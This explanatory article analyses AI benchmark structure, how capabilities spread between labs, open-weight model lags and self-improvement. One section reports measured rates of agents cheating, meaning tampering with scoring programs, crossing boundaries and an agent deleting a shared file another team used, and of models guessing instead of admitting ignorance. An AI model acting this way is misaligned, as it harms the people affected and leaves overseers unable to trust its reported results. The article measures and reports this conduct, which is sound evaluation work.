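The index gives each model only one value of C, so it assumes a single dimension. It can still be used to find where that assumption fails. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to keep the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and estimate C again from one field's tests alone. The results differ somewhat from the general index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a general score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

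Astra's scores in the two fields differ by 6 points. This gap is real but much smaller than a year's progress, since the general index rose 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra. Such gaps can also shrink. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose mathematics scores were within a point of their general scores.

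### One ability or many?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at the same time.

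AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned from fairly unselected web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once.

Benchmark scores could rise together because models have one general ability or because developers improve many separate abilities at once, and the scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI considers the second principal component of the scores weak evidence that the abilities are separate, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

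Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes the claim that a single number summarises the scores well from the claim that a single ability causes them. The first can be true without the second. If each test draws on a sample of many small skills, and the samples overlap, the scores will be correlated even without a general ability. This is a third possibility, between Epoch AI's two worlds.

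To test whether these capabilities are separate, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into the training data, then checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which would make the capabilities look more separate than they are.

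A more direct test is to train a model on one skill and measure the others. If practising programming also improves its legal work, that supports the deep world; if not, that supports the contingent one. In *Absolute Zero*, a model that practised only on code also improved at mathematics. But training on code and tools rarely makes models better at following precise instructions, according to the Artificial Analysis employee who spoke to Ai2. Some abilities therefore seem to have more in common than others, which neither extreme predicts.

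Developers' spending is harder to interpret. They invest heavily in practice environments for particular industries, which they would have less need to do if one kind of training improved everything. But training in those environments might still improve a wide range of capabilities. This matters for forecasts because if each capability needs its own training, developers have to pay for every improvement, and general progress would slow when investment slowed.

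### How release dates inflate correlations

Suppose two models from 2022 score 10% and 20% on one test, and 20% and 10% on another. Two models from 2026 score 80% and 90% on the first test, and 90% and 80% on the second. Within each year, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other. But the correlation between the tests across all four models is 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement, because both newer models beat both older ones on both tests. Using ranks instead of scores lowers the correlation to 0.6, which is still high given these reversals.

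This affects the best-known evidence for a general factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as one mathematics test predicts another. But some of the benchmarks cover models released many years apart. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI says this range helps explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models differ. Its categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison doesn't isolate agency either.

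One remedy is to compare only models from the same period. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* did this with four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The earlier group had only eight models and the last had four, so the drop could be due to chance.

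Another approach is to remove the effect of time statistically. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from July 2026 on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different effort settings. Zhu applied factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and about half of the differences between models on that factor were associated with release date. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the first factor's share was 59.6%. The size of this drop is uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop.

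Zhu's adjustment also removes some real progress, because newer models are more capable. The adjusted figure therefore doesn't mean that only 59.6% of the original factor was real, but it is the better guide for choosing between two models released in the same month.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in open models' scores appeared to be a stand-in for size. Zhu reports that removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation in that data from 0.64 to 0.48. Larger models do better on nearly everything, but this doesn't establish whether size improves one ability or many.

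### One factor, three or eight

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors, and Zhu describes several of their studies. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. Ryan Burnell and others found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and Maimon and others found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variation.

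The studies disagree partly because they use different rules for deciding when a factor is large enough to count. Maimon and others used a looser rule than parallel analysis, so they were likely to keep more factors. The choice of models and tests also matters. Burnell's three factors were reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A set of tests made up mostly of mathematics and programming would be unlikely to separate them.

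The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks on 18 predefined capabilities, points out the more basic problem that factor analysis finds only abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model has an ability, or every model lacks it, it explains none of the variation in scores and can't appear as a factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so it could not appear as a factor in an analysis of models like these, however important it is for general AI.

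Language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have "jagged" abilities, meaning strong in some places and weak in others, although the ADeLe Team considers these claims inconsistent. A general factor describes how models differ from each other, and they can all differ from people in the same way. For example, if all models are strong at recalling facts and weak at remembering last week's conversation, they are all jagged, but this doesn't distinguish one model from another.

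### Four axes and nine kinds of human

Including people among the test-takers can reveal such shared weaknesses. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale cannot rank the difficulty of the two benchmarks correctly for both groups. A statistical model from September 2026 therefore extends Epoch AI's index to four axes and adds nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts.

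Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, which set how much each ability counts. In outline:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% on an exam with four options per question. The formula adds the abilities together, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. That may be unrealistic for agents, since excellent knowledge won't help an agent that can't click the right button. The researchers also tried a version in which a task requires every ability at once, but the calculation didn't converge.

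They named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

- Fluid intelligence: ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all puzzles that most people find easy
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: questions from GPQA and from tests of hazardous chemistry and biology, as well as FrontierMath
- Agentic capabilities: long tasks such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index
- Older question answering: tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA

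The last axis may reflect the age of the tests more than an ability, because its purest benchmarks have no scores for models released after mid-2024.

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required that experts do at least as well as skilled generalists on every axis, with similar rules for other human tiers. The runs still produced different axes until the researchers added a softer assumption, that each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

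The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the single index did, which suggests that one dimension isn't enough when people are included. But the ten final runs produced two different placements of the human tiers, and both fitted the scores equally well. In six runs, the best models had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence and were reaching skilled generalists on agentic tasks. In the other four, models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence but would soon pass every human tier on agentic tasks.

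The majority forecast was that AI would reach expert level on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and the level of top performers by mid-2028. Days after this forecast, ARC Prize published the results in which Astra beat the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. The results fit the claim that AI had passed the average person, but they don't test the predictions for expert and top-performer level, because the human players were members of the public. ARC-AGI-3 also isn't one of the three tests that define the fluid intelligence axis.

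The result does cast doubt on the forecast's assumption of a steady trend. On ARC-AGI-3, AI went from far behind ordinary people to ahead of them in one release. Progress was also fast on ARC-AGI-2, which does help define the axis. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition entry in December scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The forecasters used 60% as the score for an average person. But these entries were built for the competition, so their scores may not reflect the fluid intelligence of general models.

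The expert dates have a weaker basis than the others because no domain expert in the data had a score on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. The experts' position on the axis depends heavily on assuming that they do at least as well as generalists, and a specialist in organic chemistry may have no advantage at visual puzzles.

### How separate is agency?

The four-axis model gives agency its own axis, but only under strong assumptions, and an AI model can still be high or low on all four axes at once. Zhu tested more directly whether agency is separate, using twelve benchmarks. Four of them measured professional or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests in which an agent serves customers. If agency were clearly separate, these four should form their own factor.

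Under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the analysis found only one factor, with or without the adjustment for release date, so the four agentic benchmarks did not form a separate group. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the four did group together, but only loosely, and their factor was strongly correlated with one of the others (0.67).

Zhu also hid one agentic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average score on those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. So the scores contain some information that a single index doesn't capture. But the extra factors improved predictions of the non-agentic benchmarks about as much, so this information isn't specific to agency. When Zhu used another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well overall, the three factors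 predicted scores less accurately than the average did.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted models' scores on agentic benchmarks from their results on ordinary ones. From about 60,000 questions in 19 ordinary benchmarks, they selected small sets whose results best matched the scores of 14 models on four agentic benchmarks. They then predicted the score of a model they had left out, with an average error of under 4 percentage points. The method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

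With so many questions and so few models, results on some questions would match the agentic scores by chance, which is why testing on left-out models matters. The questions covered several parts of agency, including planning, tool calls and debugging, but none was a long task in which an agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. The predictions still worked, which suggests that differences in agency among these models come mostly from differences in skills that short tasks can test.

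Agency is therefore only weakly separate from general capability in the scores of existing models. Buyers can guess a model's rank as an agent fairly well from its general index, but they should still test it on the intended work, since a few points can reverse the order of two close competitors.

Agency and general capability are correlated, but they aren't the same thing. Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness didn't preserve its reasoning between requests, although its parameters were the same. Benchmark tables usually give each model one score per test, so they can't show how much a developer could change a model's agency by changing the software around it.

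## Which capabilities competition spreads and which it keeps apart

A company that wants to match a rival's agent can copy some of what went into it but has to build the rest itself. Competitors' models should end up similar in capabilities that come mostly from material everyone can get, and stay different for longer in capabilities that depend on what a company keeps to itself.

### How a capability reaches other developers

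Capabilities spread most widely through public text. Developers train their base models on much the same web pages, books and code, so the models all learn common knowledge without any developer copying a rival.

Published methods also spread capabilities. Most developers now train reasoning with GRPO, which DeepSeek invented and described openly. Even when a method is unpublished, it helps other developers to know that the result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

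Researchers also take what they know to their next employer. This helps leading labs at least as much as the labs behind them, because the leading labs pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

The most contentious route is distillation from a rival's model. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has complained that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it works. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1's reasoning into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

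Distillation works less well on small models. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored only 28.9%.

### What stays inside a company

A developer can learn how GRPO works in an afternoon, but then needs thousands of tasks, simulated computers for the model to practise on, and programs that grade the results. Rivals can't download these environments and graders, and they can't tell from a model's answers how its developer scored them. Distillation doesn't fully replace them, because a model that must handle a wide range of situations typically also needs to learn from its own mistakes.

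Developers invest heavily in such environments, but Epoch AI doesn't say how much. The nearest evidence is about compute. AI companies use most of the compute they pay for on experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though both could copy ideas from the leaders. This suggests that getting a known idea to work is expensive, but it doesn't show how much of the cost comes from building environments.

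User data is private too. If a programmer rejects an agent's change and writes a different one, the company that runs the agent can learn from the correction. A company that lets people download its model usually doesn't see the correction. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) considers training on user feedback a possible way for closed developers to dominate.

A rival can see what a harness does and build something similar, but the best results may come from a harness and model that one company developed together. The harness alone changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on tests of agentic work but that Claude gave users a better experience. They attribute that experience to Anthropic's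 harness, Claude Code.

A company's competitors can't train on the outputs of models it hasn't released, and they can't copy its compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

### A prediction for each capability

If these routes and barriers matter as much as they seem to, they should affect the five capabilities differently.

| Capability | What spreads it | What holds it back | Prediction |
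|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Public text, shared model designs | Compute for larger base models | Developers end up close together, with short lags on tests of knowledge |
| Instruction following | Published methods, rivals' answers | Each company's graders and priorities | Every model answers requests, but precision varies by company |
| Planning | Published methods, rivals' written reasoning | Compute, reasoning that companies hide | Rivals catch up within months on problems with checkable answers |
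| Agency | Published methods, records of agents at work | Environments, user data, harnesses | Rivals take longer than for planning, especially on real work |
| Self-improvement | Staff moves, some published methods | Unreleased models, compute, results of experiments | The largest and longest-lasting differences |

The prediction for representation requires only that rival base models know and can do roughly the same things. The claim that every model has the same internal encoding is separate and disputed.

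The prediction for instruction following already holds fairly well. The leading models' IFBench scores in May 2026 differed by more than 20 points, and models from the same company tended to score alike. The scores don't show the cause of these differences, so attributing them to private graders and priorities is an inference.

### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a test of the other predictions. Many of the best come from Chinese companies with much less compute than the leading American companies. The time open-weight models take to match a closed model's capability is therefore a rough measure of how fast that capability spreads.

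*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a public closed model scored at least as high on an index of many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

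This sort of lag measures the past. It doesn't show how long the follower will need to reach today's best model, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Forecasts of that time are much less reliable. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended a trend line and concluded that open models would catch up on December 3, 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

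To compare capabilities, we need lags on narrower tests. Cloutier and colleagues chose a set of benchmarks for each of three periods and measured how long open models took to match particular closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) did the same for METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. For cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute estimates the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry reports Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

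| Test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Overall, average from January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Knowledge, simple mathematics and short programs, 2024 | 7 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Written reasoning, 2024–25 | 8.5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Reasoning about furniture photos, 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Agentic work, 2025–26 | 4.8 to 6 | Cloutier and colleagues |
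| Length of software tasks, 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Planning passes its test, since open models matched the first reasoning model in 8.5 months. But the evidence goes against the prediction that agency spreads more slowly than planning, because open models caught up on agentic work in at most 6 months.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the reasoning figure is older and followers have generally become faster. Cloutier and colleagues find that the catch-up time halves with each period. The drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is nearly a halving, but in their other agentic comparison, catching up took 6 months. Compared only with overall lags from 2026, agentic work looks slightly slower to spread, taking 4.4 to 6 months rather than 3 or 4.

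However, the choice of test can affect the measured lag more than the choice of capability does. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. By then it had caught up on the index that Raschka uses, but it was still 12.1 points behind on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, and DeepSeek didn't close that gap until May 2025. The lag was therefore 4.3 or 8.5 months depending on the test, a larger difference than the one between agentic work and the overall index.

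It is also unclear whether hacking skills spread at a different speed from other capabilities. Comparing Epoch AI's six to seven months with Raschka's three suggests that they spread unusually slowly. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the opposite with GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from six months earlier, while its hacking ability was similar to that of one from four months earlier. The two comparisons use different models and tests, so neither establishes that hacking skills are an exception.

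The measured lags also probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers can build practice environments that closely resemble a public test, though the private benchmarks might also happen to cover skills on which open models are weaker. Either way, it's easier to match a rival's scores than its usefulness. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, but still preferred Fable for their daily work.

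The evidence on representation is thinner. The seven-month lag dates from 2024 and comes from a mixed set of tests, two of which mainly measure knowledge. More recently, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. "Every gain comes from post-training", the company wrote, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.3 then became the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. So the older base model already supported much better performance, and Z.ai had lacked the right further training. This supports the idea that base models spread more easily than what developers add to them, but it is one company's account of one model.

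### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Two models can have the same abilities and still behave differently. Suppose each answers 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. On the other 40, one model guesses wrong 24 times and answers "I don't know" 16 times, while the other guesses wrong twice and answers "I don't know" 38 times. A user can trust the second model's answers much more.

Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with a test called AA-Omniscience. The score is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. The two models in the example would score 60% and 5%. The company published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and for the Claude and Gemini models below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

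The security company Gray Swan measures a different tendency, how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

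| Developer | Guesses instead of admitting ignorance | Cheats on agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% | Gemini 4 models: 8.0% to 19.5% |

The models rank in opposite order in the two columns. OpenAI's model cheats least and guesses most, so honesty doesn't seem to be a single trait that a company either trains into its models or doesn't. The guessing rates were measured at different effort settings, maximum for Astra and Opus 5.5 but high for Carbon, which could explain part of the difference in those rates.

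Across the 20 models in Gray Swan's test, cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs to 62.8%, the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which is far below Gemini's rate but wide enough that small differences between models with similar rates mean little. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

Tendencies can change within one or two releases. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. OpenAI's reputation changed even faster. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, published in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Forkast reports that METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before. By December, GPT-6.2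 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test, one of the lowest rates. Because these are different tests, nobody has measured how much OpenAI improved, but it went from worse than Anthropic to slightly better.

Tendencies such as cheating may not spread the way abilities do. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in ability, yet the four in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. One explanation is that a company can copy a rival's successful solutions without copying the grader that penalised cheating. But xAI's Grok 4.7, a closed model, cheated in 50.9% of runs, and the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A developer's effort to prevent cheating probably matters more than whether it publishes its models' parameters. Both explanations are inferences from the rates, since the test doesn't examine how the models were trained.

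### Do specialties last?

Epoch AI's 2025 data showed that Claude was weak in mathematics, but this weakness had nearly gone by Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

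The proof doesn't show that Claude is now better at mathematics than its rivals, because it is one result and not an average over many problems. Alpöge also guided the early stages, and Anthropic could concentrate on a single problem, which a benchmark doesn't allow. But it would be unreasonable to call mathematics a lasting weakness of a model that helped to prove the most famous open conjecture in the subject.

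Claude's strength in programming has lasted longer than its weakness in mathematics, since Fable 5.1 still beat Astra in software engineering. Compute alone doesn't explain this. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, yet fewer than 1% of people in an informal survey named Gemini as their preferred AI for coding. Some Google DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them give up Claude.

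The difference between what spreads and what stays private may explain this. Mathematics has public problems and answers that a program can check, so Anthropic could improve at it without anything that belonged to a rival. A rival trying to match Claude at programming needs environments, a good harness and feedback from programmers, who mostly use Claude already. But Anthropic may instead have kept investing more in programming than others did. The measured scores fit both explanations.

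A lead can also disappear when companies start competing on a different capability. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company finds a new way to make models useful, such as written reasoning or agents, and the others work out how and catch up. By then someone has started the next cycle. Interconnects similarly argues that the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. OpenAI was first with reasoning, which gave it a lead of months there. DeepSeek managed to copy it, but that didn't give DeepSeek a lead in agents.

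### Can a leader pull away?

Self-improvement could break this cycle. If a company's best model speeds up its research and nobody else can use that model, each advance brings the next one sooner for that company alone. Epoch AI considers this a reason the gap between companies might widen even if the gap in compute doesn't.

In the first five months of 2026, open models were an average of four months and 8 points behind on Epoch AI's capability index. A simple calculation can therefore assume that the leader gains 2 points a month, rising to 4 if its research speeds up.

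- If followers still copy every advance four months later, the lag stays at four months, but the gap grows to 16 points.
- If followers keep gaining only 2 points a month, then after a year they are 32 points behind, and the lag has doubled to eight months.

The gap in ability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays steady, including for agents. Mozilla assumes that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as models 4.4 months behind them. At METR's more recent estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, they can handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

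The lag in months hasn't grown much, if at all. Epoch AI estimated it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's different index gave three in December. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, which had since narrowed to four to seven. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to after October 2025. If that acceleration had let Anthropic pull ahead of everyone else, the lag should have started to grow during 2026. The measurements show little or no growth, at least for public models and mostly public tests. The claim that imitation has kept pace is an inference from those measurements.

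The largest gap in this evidence is that it leaves out unreleased models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic may have had Mythos for 114 days before it released Fable 5. Followers also delay their releases, so a leader's lead in training is longer than its lead in release only if its delay is longer than the follower's. Suppose Fable 5.1 also waited 114 days, while Kimi K3.1 Pro waited 30. The models were released 64 days apart, but they would have finished training 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days apart. If the leader used its model for research before releasing it, the resulting head start would not show up in any public comparison.

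Leading companies can also choose how much to share. If a company sells access to its best model, rivals can use it to write code and can train on its outputs. The company can slow both by keeping the model for itself or for selected customers, but it then loses revenue that would pay for compute. The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic's research show that companies already consider some of this knowledge worth hiding.

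Copying the leader can help a company catch up, but to get ahead, the company needs ideas that the leader doesn't have. Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute will find these ideas faster, since testing them takes compute and the leaders can copy anything that others publish. It expects distillation to make up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

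The prediction for self-improvement remains untested. Outsiders have estimates of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic but no comparable estimates for its rivals, so they can't calculate a lag between them. If OpenAI and Google have sped up by a similar amount, self-improvement would be another capability that competition spreads, and the companies with the most compute could pull away from the rest together.
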